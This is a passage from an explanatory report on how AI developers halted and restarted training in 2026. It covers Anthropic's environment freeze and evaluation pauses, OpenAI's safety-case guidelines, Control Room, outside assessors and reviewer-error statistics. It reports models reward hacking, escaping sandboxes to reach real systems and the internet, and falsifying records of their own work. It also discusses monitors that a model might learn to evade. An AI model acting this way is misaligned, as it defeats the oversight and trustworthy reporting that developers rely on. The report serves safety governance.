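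Anthropic could go back to an earlier checkpoint, an advantage over reactor operators, who can't undo the wear on a breaker. Changing the environments mattered as much as the checkpoint, since the same tasks would probably have taught the same habits again. Choosing a checkpoint is hard because a habit may already be there but too rare to notice. Anthropic did not publish how it checked the checkpoint it went back to.

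### The April freeze

Anthropic had been building tools to catch such habits since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it had detected only late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers (programs that sort good cases from bad) into an automated review of every environment before and during training. But a person still had to rule on each flagged environment, and by spring flaws were appearing faster than people could review them.

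Suppose the monitors flag 20 environments a week and reviewers can deal with 15. The backlog grows by five a week and reaches 60 after twelve weeks. If new environments stop arriving, the same reviewers can clear it in four weeks.

A second problem was that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Staff traced the accident to several misconfigurations and found other faults in code that had become messy over time.

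In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. The teams responsible for quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software, while environment owners tested and fixed their environments. Rewards and environments now have to conform to an agreed specification, and new technical measures make accidental training on the chain of thought less likely. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and then re-certified under a rebuilt review process before it could enter another training run.

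Re-certification clears each environment for restart separately. This puts somewhat less pressure on the reviewers, because a training run can usually go ahead without one doubtful task, whereas a reactor can't start without its breakers. It also partly separates duties if the owner makes the repair and somebody else certifies it. Anthropic has not said who does the certifying and has not published the specification.

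The rule applies only to environments that someone has fixed, so a flawed one that nobody flagged could stay in the training mix. Anthropic concedes that some go undetected. If monitors flagged 100 flawed environments and those were four-fifths of all flawed ones, another 25 would remain. The freeze helped only temporarily, because new environments started arriving again when it ended. The specification is probably a more lasting improvement, since it can prevent some flaws instead of leaving reviewers to find them.

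### Real faults dismissed as false alarms

Some flawed environments stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives. Anthropic did not publish how often or why reviewers did this, or whether it happened before or after the April freeze. Workload and a loose rule for dismissing flags could cause such mistakes without anyone being careless.

In a hypothetical mix of 1,000 environments, 50 are flawed. The monitors catch 45 of those and wrongly flag 95 sound ones. Reviewers face 140 flags, about two-thirds of them false, and may come to expect the next one to be false, as the Therac-25's operators did with its pauses. One reviewer checking them all in a 40-hour week would have about 17 minutes for each.

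In that time the reviewer might read ten of the model's attempts at the task. If the model exploits the flaw in 5 per cent of attempts, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of those ten will show it.

If reviewers may dismiss a flag when they find nothing wrong, more than half of the flaws of this kind go back into training. But if they must first explain what set off the monitor, ten honest attempts aren't enough to dismiss the flag, and the environment stays out of training. OpenAI's 30-minute rule assigns the burden of proof in the same way.

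In this example, a stricter criterion could keep nearly a tenth of the sound environments waiting, and their owners would want them back. Fewer false flags would give reviewers more time for each flag and owners less reason to complain.

Anthropic is trying both remedies. At the end of August it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expected to work more closely with environment owners to make its monitors more precise. The owners know their tasks best but may also want the flag dismissed, so it seems better to have them explain the task and let someone else decide whether to dismiss it. A second reviewer could also re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags without seeing the first verdict. This independent check would take little effort and would let Anthropic estimate how often its reviewers are wrong.

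### The pauses after July

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards in an outside evaluator's test environment. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before outside tests resumed, Anthropic asked evaluators to commit to a set of practices:

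- They verify the isolation of the test environment before every evaluation.
- They have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and to stop and report if it succeeds.
- They confirm that each task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for another way through.

Anthropic searched recent transcripts and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandboxes. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none had compromised an outside system. On 31 August, Anthropic's own evaluations were running again while staff were still dealing with these problems. The Department of Energy's distinction between pre-start and post-start findings would have been useful here, because someone would have had to write down why the misconfigurations could wait.

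The company also paused its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Monitoring is trickier in training than in testing because a model that loses points whenever the monitor catches it may learn to avoid getting caught. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid this incentive but did not explain how.

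By the end of August most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments were waiting for manual review, and others for an updated classifier. Holding them back seems right, but manual review adds to people's workload, and a shortage of human attention had been part of the problem in the spring.

Anthropic had also set conditions for staff to return to their normal work. In early April, as part of a separate security effort, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from pretraining or RL to similar work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria are better than a return date, which can arrive before the work is finished. However, Anthropic admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those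 run by third parties. Teams could apparently meet their exit criteria without closing that gap.

### A delayed start to pretraining

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns general patterns from a vast amount of text and other data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

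Amodei said the delay was "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. He had reassigned dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving over 100 more. The company was also setting up highly restricted computing clusters. Smaller-scale research continued, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).

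Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident or credible fear of one prompted the decision. Anthropic postponed the start of a run rather than stopping one, so it has no fault to repair and needs another criterion for going ahead. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January, which leaves the judgment to Anthropic without specifying how much progress would be enough.

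A security test would be fairly easy to write. Anthropic could hire a team of attackers and require that they fail to reach the weights within a set time. An alignment test is harder to write because the new model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from older models and small runs, which have the same limits here as they did at OpenAI.

Anthropic will also face pressure to start on time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up half its lead. The company also listed its shares on 19 November, so it now has public investors to answer to.

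Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It also reports that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real, but the prospectus can't show whether six weeks is enough.

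Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches describes a narrower pause, which covers some newer models and lasts until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. It also notes that two updated models came out on 9 November.

### Who signs

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, according to the policy's version log (Anthropic, 2026). The main approval roles come from version 3.0, issued in February and described in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund).

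A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains, among other things, why it is continuing development and deployment. In some cases that decision rests partly on marginal risk, the danger Anthropic's models add to what other developers already create. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board's members, must then approve the report. Version 3.2 also lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

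These approvals apply to a risk report, not to the restart of a particular run. Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, though Version 3.1 makes clear that the company may still pause whenever it thinks fit. Williams and Freund describe no procedure for ending such a pause, and Anthropic's August account names no approver and records no vote or dissent for the February rollback, the April freeze or the summer restarts. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its board to sign off before it deploys models above a certain capability level. A similar rule for restarting large training runs would take little effort and would identify who was responsible for the January decision.

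Nearly everything public about these halts is self-reported, including the 10 per cent figure, the re-certification and the exit criteria. The admission about dismissed flags is more believable than the rest because Anthropic had little to gain from it. Each year a third party checks whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments under the policy, but that check may not cover the re-certification of environments.

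Outsiders can examine more when Anthropic gives them access. METR, the evaluation group that also examined OpenAI, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how fast the company's models were improving, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also planned an independent review with METR of the summer's incidents. Outside assessors placed in the company could review its restarts in the same way, for example by re-examining a sample of dismissed flags or by asking in January what evidence had satisfied Amodei.

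## Rules written in 2026 for restarting AI training

Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model once it is satisfied with its progress, but it has not published what would satisfy it. In August 2026 a critic of the AI developers described the same gap across the industry. The critic had searched the companies' safety policies and related research, partly with an AI model's help, and found numbers for the level of ability at which a company must act, but almost none for the conditions it must meet before resuming.

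For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks if a model in development reaches the Critical level, and halts development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet "a Critical standard". According to the critic, OpenAI had never published that standard, so outsiders had to assume that whatever safeguards it accepted were good enough. The critic wanted companies to publish their criteria before judging a model, because a company that writes them afterwards can fit them to the result.

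The one real exception was the set of five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, defined for protecting a model's weights. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them. The levels could help Anthropic decide by January whether its weights are safe from theft, but not whether an agent that has escaped from a sandbox may run again.

### A stricter limit for restarting

The closest proposal the critic found came from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. It sets a stricter threshold for resuming than for pausing.

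Suppose a company halts a run when the model tries to escape in two or more of 100 tests. Staff add a safeguard, repeat the 100 tests, and restart if they see fewer than two attempts. If the model's true rate is 2 per cent and the safeguard does nothing, the model will still pass about 40 per cent of the time. If staff may repeat the tests once more after a failure, it will pass about 64 per cent of the time. If the rule instead required no attempts in 300 tests, the same model would pass only about once in 430 times.

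A stricter numerical limit helps only with what the tests measure. Alaga and Schuett do not specify which precautions are adequate for each dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arrived at a similar structure and acknowledged that this question needs more research.

Companies may be avoiding the question, but it is also hard to answer. Staff can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability once, but to show that it won't use the ability, they have to rule out circumstances that nobody has thought of.

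Some people would define the criterion by the harm to outsiders. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who argued that a company should do RL only if it can guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that the difficulty of guaranteeing this is the company's problem. This criterion is clear, but no finite set of tests can guarantee that a company meets it. Thezvi would accept some expected damage if the company could pay for it and did, but not if the damage might be unlimited. That seems more workable, although someone would still have to estimate the worst case.

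### OpenAI's September guidelines

On 28 September, eight days after a model had reached the internet during training, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The word "continuing" means the recommendation covers restarts as well as first starts.

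Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system, but OpenAI wants to use them during training too. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as they are in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

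Suppose OpenAI has halted a run because the model got out through a store of saved web pages. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes most of the technical work the team would then have to do.

Software agents and people search the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating. Staff adjust the graders, the programs that award points, so that cheating loses points. The graders must not see the model's chain of thought, which Anthropic also tries to keep out of training. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests, and sets thresholds that block the run. These thresholds are useful because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model knows it is being tested. They are the closest the guidelines come to a numerical restart criterion, though someone still has to choose the numbers.

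The team then uses saved copies of the model to attack the sandbox, the computers that host it, and every service it could reach, including the store of web pages. Staff must first analyse whether these attacks are safe, because they involve asking a capable model to break out.

Monitoring has to catch as many of the known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. A priority alert goes to a person on call, and if nobody acknowledges it in time, the run pauses automatically. The agents' transcripts go into write-once storage, which would prevent an agent or an embarrassed employee from changing a record later. The storage would also preserve any entry that was false when it was written, and OpenAI's agents have tried to falsify records of their own work.

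### Dissent and vetoes

According to the journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also require a dissent report as part of approval. Another team member writes it, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. NASA's two dissenters in 2006 believed in their objections, but this team member has to look for objections even if they agree with the team. Making objection part of the job makes it easier to object, but it may also make the objections easier to dismiss.

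The safety case then goes to senior reviewers, including the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the research lead or vice president responsible for a run is also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance review.

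Giving a veto to the person who runs the training does no harm, because a veto can only stop training. But that person has an interest in letting training continue, and the chief scientist may have one too, so much of the separation of duties depends on the head of safety. The performance reviews could help if they reward managers for reporting problems early, but if they mainly punish managers for having incidents, managers will have a reason to call fewer things incidents.

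The blogger thezvi welcomed the vetoes but wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have them too, so that they aren't all held at one level of management. He also wanted any attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Counting every attempt would remove some of the doubt about severity ratings like those in OpenAI's replay tests. He objected more broadly that even the full list would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

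Two other provisions apply after approval. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would start a prepared plan to pause every run that relies on that safety case. Staff should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or score other models. Going back to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did in February, doesn't remove bad data that the later version has already produced for other projects.

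After a serious incident, researchers would look for the cause by removing suspected ingredients from the training or by sampling the model's behaviour again. OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ended. The guidelines would be stronger if they also required the training run to stay halted until the researchers had found the cause or recorded it as unknown.

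### From proposal to practice

The guidelines cover only RL training, and OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn them into fixed rules. By late September, it had begun applying the guidelines internally. Its later announcements show which parts had become requirements by the end of November.

| Rule at OpenAI | Published status |
|---|---|
| Teams pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false | In use by 18 August |
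| Every research job that runs agents has an approved safety case | In force by 12 November |
| The system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds | In use across research computers by 12 November |
| A model passes a safety review before moving to the next stage of development | In force by 18 November |
| Dissent report, individual vetoes, write-once transcripts, automatic pause after an unacknowledged alert | Recommended on 28 September, with work on them under way |
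| Framework for safety cases | In preparation on 28 September |

A system called Control Room enforces the requirement for an approved safety case. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job requests an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor decides to stop the job, Control Room marks the number as terminated and refuses further requests. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores permissions temporarily to handle the large number of requests.

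OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs and could forget to include the check there. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if Control Room itself fails. This avoids the problem at the Tokyo Stock Exchange, where the failure that made a halt necessary also disabled the normal ways of halting.

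Control Room makes it possible to enforce a restart clearance, but someone still has to decide when to give one. A job gets its number when it starts, so a researcher might be able to restart a stopped job under a new number while its safety case is still approved. OpenAI should therefore suspend the safety case along with the job after a serious alert.

The automatic pause also applies only when nobody acknowledges an alert, so it would probably not have stopped the run in which the model escaped on 20 September. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run continued, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The older 30-minute rule is stronger because it calls for a pause whenever the reviewers remain unsure. OpenAI needs both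 rules, because reviewers may fail to answer an alert or may answer it and be unable to tell what is happening.

### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal advisory body made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Leadership can reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions.

The September vetoes are hard to reconcile with this arrangement, because a veto has little effect if leadership can reject it too. The finished framework should state whether the chief executive can overrule the head of safety, and whether the board committee can block a restart that all the senior reviewers support.

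The committee also depends on the company for much of its information. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee receives regular reports on technical assessments of models and has regular contact with the safety and security teams. The guidelines would improve on this by letting the committee see the safety cases and giving auditors enough access to check them.

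On 18 November OpenAI described its procedure less firmly, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. This wording allows a review without requiring one. A reasonable argument for it is that OpenAI runs too many research jobs for a board committee to consider each one. Salem's procedure similarly let the operations manager clear simple restarts, but it also specified which cases had to go to the safety committee. OpenAI could do the same by requiring a review after any sandbox escape. As worded, the November statement would allow a restart even after an escape without either body seeing it.

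### The federal practices of 16 October

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices cover incidents in which AI agents undermine their operators' rules or safeguards without being instructed to. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

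The practices advise developers to notify the government and to confirm containment before agents resume work. Confirming containment is the step most directly relevant to a restart, but its strength as a restart criterion depends on how hard someone tries to disprove containment. OpenAI's staff might have considered the three failed connections of 6 July a confirmation.

The agencies drew on NIST's existing guide to cybersecurity incidents and its experience of testing frontier models, which makes the practices easier for security teams to adopt. But staff normally respond to a break-in by removing the intruder and restoring the system it attacked, whereas an escaped agent is both the intruder and the system they want to restore. Staff still need to close its route out and change the stolen passwords, but reviewers also need evidence about what the agent will try next.

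### Legal duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act. Its processes for assessing and reducing serious risks apply to models OpenAI has released. They apply to internal use only in some cases, when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

An agent that escapes during training might fall into that last category, but a framework built mainly around released models is poorly suited to deciding whether training may restart. It is unclear whether either law gives anyone outside the company a say in that decision. The NRC had a say in restarting North Anna after the earthquake.

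A court could also set a condition for restarting. In late September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party. The order would take the restart decision away from OpenAI, but it would need to specify who the third party was and what the guardrails had to achieve. Otherwise "approved" would be as vague as "adequate". Some commentators doubted the case on free-speech grounds. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry.

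### Outside assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to embed evaluators with employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The details below come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is assessing whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether tests or internal use have revealed such behaviour, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.
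- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date. Within that run it sets its own priorities, and it can sample saved copies of the model and examine the monitoring records.
- Transluce is spending six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety case documents. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them.

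If METR's run is the one that OpenAI restarted on 28 August, METR may be able to judge whether the restart turned out well. That is different from judging whether the decision was sound given the evidence at the time.

Apollo's publication terms are more specific than the others. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

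These terms are better than a simple right to delete, because readers will know that something is missing. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager restarted a run despite a failed test, and no document mentions it. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how that limited Apollo's conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's account. The most important facts about a restart may be of this kind, since pressure and informal objections often leave no written record.

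The blogger thezvi thought OpenAI had chosen good assessors but had not kept Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages, have a limited choice of people to interview, and are not checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow, though he considered the collaborations a reasonable first step. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed. It says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between technology companies and the US government.

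Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, objected more strongly, arguing that the terms made it easy for the company to hide things. During his last week there, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and wrote that nobody had a good answer.

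OpenAI had dismissed the three for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The public evidence doesn't settle that dispute. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor, which makes the limits on publishing conversations more important.

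### Checking a restart from outside

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, three days after publishing its guidelines, and described its new defences on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. An outsider trying to judge from the published record whether the restart met its criteria can confirm part of OpenAI's account. The developers of Brotli, the compression tool in which OpenAI's agents found a flaw, have published their own record of the flaw and released corrected versions, according to The Straits Times. This is good evidence that the agents found a real flaw.

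It isn't evidence that the restart met a criterion set in advance. OpenAI has not published a safety case, a dissent report or the reviewers' decisions for that restart. The guidelines were only recommendations at the time, so their absence doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a rule. But without these documents, an outsider can't tell a careful review from an informal agreement to continue.

OpenAI's latest proposal would leave much of this problem unsolved. At the end of November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model exceeds a set level of ability. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. At the first level,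 the criteria for continuing would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

Including monitoring in the criterion is progress, because someone can test it by planting misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitors catch. Perplexity is less promising. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so third parties cannot verify them. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

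A company might have good reason to keep a restart criterion secret, since publishing it could show attackers which weaknesses it tests for and teach future models how to pass. The company could still prove that it had set the criterion in advance by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document, before the tests began. Anyone who later received the document could recalculate the code and check whether the company had changed the text. Nobody could tell from the code whether the criterion was strict enough, so an outside assessor would have to read the document and be free to publish a verdict on it.

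## How much protection extra reviewers add

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 would let each of several senior reviewers veto a training run, whereas the fictional chemical plant in the specimen clearance needed four votes out of five to restart. Vetoes should let fewer unsafe restarts through. The reduction would be easy to calculate if reviewers made their mistakes independently, but they rarely do.

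### Voting rules for independent reviewers

Suppose three reviewers examine every request to restart a system. Each misses an unsafe condition 10 per cent of the time and wrongly objects to a safe system 5 per cent of the time. If all three must agree, an unsafe restart gets through only when all of them miss the problem, which happens 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 cubed). But a single mistaken objection blocks a safe restart, so the group blocks about 14 per cent of safe restarts.

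| Rule | Unsafe restarts allowed | Safe restarts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree | 1% | 9.8% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three reviewers, all must agree | 0.1% | 14.3% |

A majority vote of three reviewers stops more unsafe restarts than a single reviewer does and blocks fewer safe ones. The choice between a majority and unanimity is harder. If 50 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe, requiring unanimity stops between one and two more unsafe restarts than a majority vote does, but blocks about 129 more safe ones. That is about 95 more safe restarts blocked for each additional unsafe restart stopped.

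Whether requiring unanimity is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay and an accident would do. Repairs and commissioning after the Large Hadron Collider's 2008 accident took about 14 months. If every unsafe restart caused an accident like that, unanimity would save time overall as long as an unnecessary delay lasted less than about four and a half days. If only one unsafe restart in a hundred did, the delay would have to be shorter than about an hour. Where an accident could kill people, lost time is the wrong measure, and a much longer delay would be acceptable.

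A loose quorum can undo most of the benefit of unanimity. If only two of the three members need to attend and both must agree, the group misses 1 per cent of unsafe conditions instead of 0.1 per cent. The miss rate rises to 2.8 per cent if a manager can choose who attends. When one of the two objects, the manager could call another meeting with the absent member in the objector's place, so the restart would go ahead whenever any two of the three were willing to approve it, as in a majority vote. To prevent this, an objection should stay attached to the request until the objector withdraws it or the full group considers it.

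### When reviewers miss the same problems

Multiplying the three miss rates is correct only if one reviewer's mistake doesn't make the next reviewer's more likely. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, called such independence between two people "most unusual". Their handbook, written at Sandia Laboratories for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives formulas for estimating how often errors occur together.

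In the table below, N is the chance that the second checker, working independently, would miss a problem. The last column shows how often both checkers miss it when each has a basic miss rate of 10 per cent.

| Dependence | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | Both miss, if N = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 2.3% |
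| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 10% |

N is the second checker's chance of error when working alone. If the first checker has missed a problem, the formulas for the middle levels raise that chance part of the way from N to certainty: a twentieth of the way for low dependence, a seventh for moderate, and half for high. This limits how much even a careful second checker can help. With high dependence, a checker who almost never errs alone will still repeat about half of the first checker's misses.

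For longer sequences, the handbook makes the simplifying assumption that each task depends only on the one immediately before it. Under this assumption, three reviewers with high dependence would all miss a problem about 3 per cent of the time, 30 times as often as three independent reviewers. The true rate may be higher, because a third reviewer who knows that two colleagues have approved is probably influenced by both.

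Swain and Guttmann chose these levels by judgement. They had earlier divided the range from independence to certainty into four roughly equal parts, but rejected this because low dependence then gave much higher joint error rates than independence. For two tasks that each fail 1 per cent of the time, the joint rate was 25 times as high. A logarithmic scale put the chance of failing both tasks at 0.004 per cent when each failed 0.3 per cent of the time, which they thought would often understate the effect of human error. They called the values they chose "interim" and advised analysts to use real data wherever they had any.

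The formulas therefore reflect two experienced people's judgment of which answers are believable, and can't be used to confirm that an answer is right. The chapter also deals mainly with one person doing several tasks, so applying it to a review group is a further extrapolation.

Its advice on judging dependence is probably more useful than the numbers. Dependence rises when tasks are close together in time and place, and when people have similar status, training and responsibilities. Two supervisors from the same shift who read a printout together should count as highly dependent. Salem's owner later assigned an instruments supervisor to read every printout. That supervisor would be less dependent, because they knew how fast a breaker should open.

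More than forty years later, analysts still use the formulas unchanged. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) tried to estimate the levels from observed errors. (THERP is the handbook's method.) They used records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor to measure how often a student who failed one action also failed a later one. For the eight pairs of actions they listed, the estimated dependence ranged from 20 to 100 per cent of the way to certainty, always above the handbook's moderate level of about 14 per cent.

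These estimates are probably too high. Yang and Park had data from only 12 to 16 students for each pair, and for most pairs just one student had failed both actions. They assumed that a student unaffected by earlier mistakes would fail the second action 0.1 per cent of the time, a figure from another method. But students failed the first action in these pairs 6 to 33 per cent of the time. If the second actions were about as difficult, some students would have failed both by coincidence, and the calculation would count that as dependence. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, and a pair without any would have produced an estimate of zero. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary.

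Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the five levels do not consistently span the possible values of dependence. In a newer NRC model, published in 2021, analysts ask how the first failure changes the situation for whoever acts next. This suits a review group better than choosing a level from a list, because a senior engineer's signature on an approval, for example, changes how the next reader approaches the same evidence.

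### One false screen, several signatures

A common-cause failure is more damaging than ordinary dependence. Suppose the three independent reviewers all rely on one display that makes an unsafe system look safe 5 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity would let through 5.1 per cent of unsafe restarts (5 per cent, plus 0.1 per cent of the remaining 95 per cent). A hundred reviewers using the same display would still let through 5 per cent.

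The common cause also weakens the case for unanimity. If the display is false 5 per cent of the time, a majority vote lets through about 7.7 per cent of unsafe restarts. That is only about one and a half times as many as unanimity lets through, compared with 28 times as many when the display is always accurate. Unanimity still blocks 14 per cent of safe restarts, assuming the display never makes a safe system look dangerous.

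In February 2025 thieves took $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept the funds in a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline, and several people had to approve any transfer. They approved transfers through a web interface supplied by another company, Safe. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), investigators found that the attackers had apparently broken into a Safe developer's computer and used it to insert their own code.

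The code left the interface working normally except when Bybit was about to make a transaction. The signers saw what appeared to be a routine internal transfer, but their approval gave the attackers control of the wallet, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. NUS FinTech Lab's *Is the Bybit $1.5B Hack Crypto's Biggest Wake-Up Call* reports that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

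The attackers did not have to bribe or impersonate any signers, and another signer using the same interface would probably have approved the transfer too. Testing the interface beforehand with harmless transfers from another account might not have helped either, because the attackers' code targeted Bybit.

The signers had another source of information in the hardware devices that held their signing keys, which they used for each approval. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they signed without verifying the full details on these devices. That check may be hard if the device shows a transaction as code that few people can read. Still, one signer who decoded the transaction on a separate computer could have noticed that it was not a transfer.

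In the calculation, if one of the three reviewers reads a separate instrument that the false display doesn't affect, requiring unanimity lets through about 0.6 per cent of unsafe restarts instead of 5.1 per cent. No number of extra reviewers reading the original display could achieve that. But the reviewer with the separate instrument needs a veto, because under majority voting the other two would outvote them whenever the display was false, and the miss rate would stay at 7.7 per cent. The LHC had a similar problem when a camera near the carbon block revealed mistimed magnets but its result did not count towards the overall verdict.

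A review group can therefore gain more from tracing the sources of its information than from adding members. Three reviewers may cite a log, a summary and a dashboard without realising that the summary and the dashboard both came from the log. If an AI agent falsified the log, as some agents at OpenAI tried to do, it would mislead all three reviewers.

### Nurses who check each other

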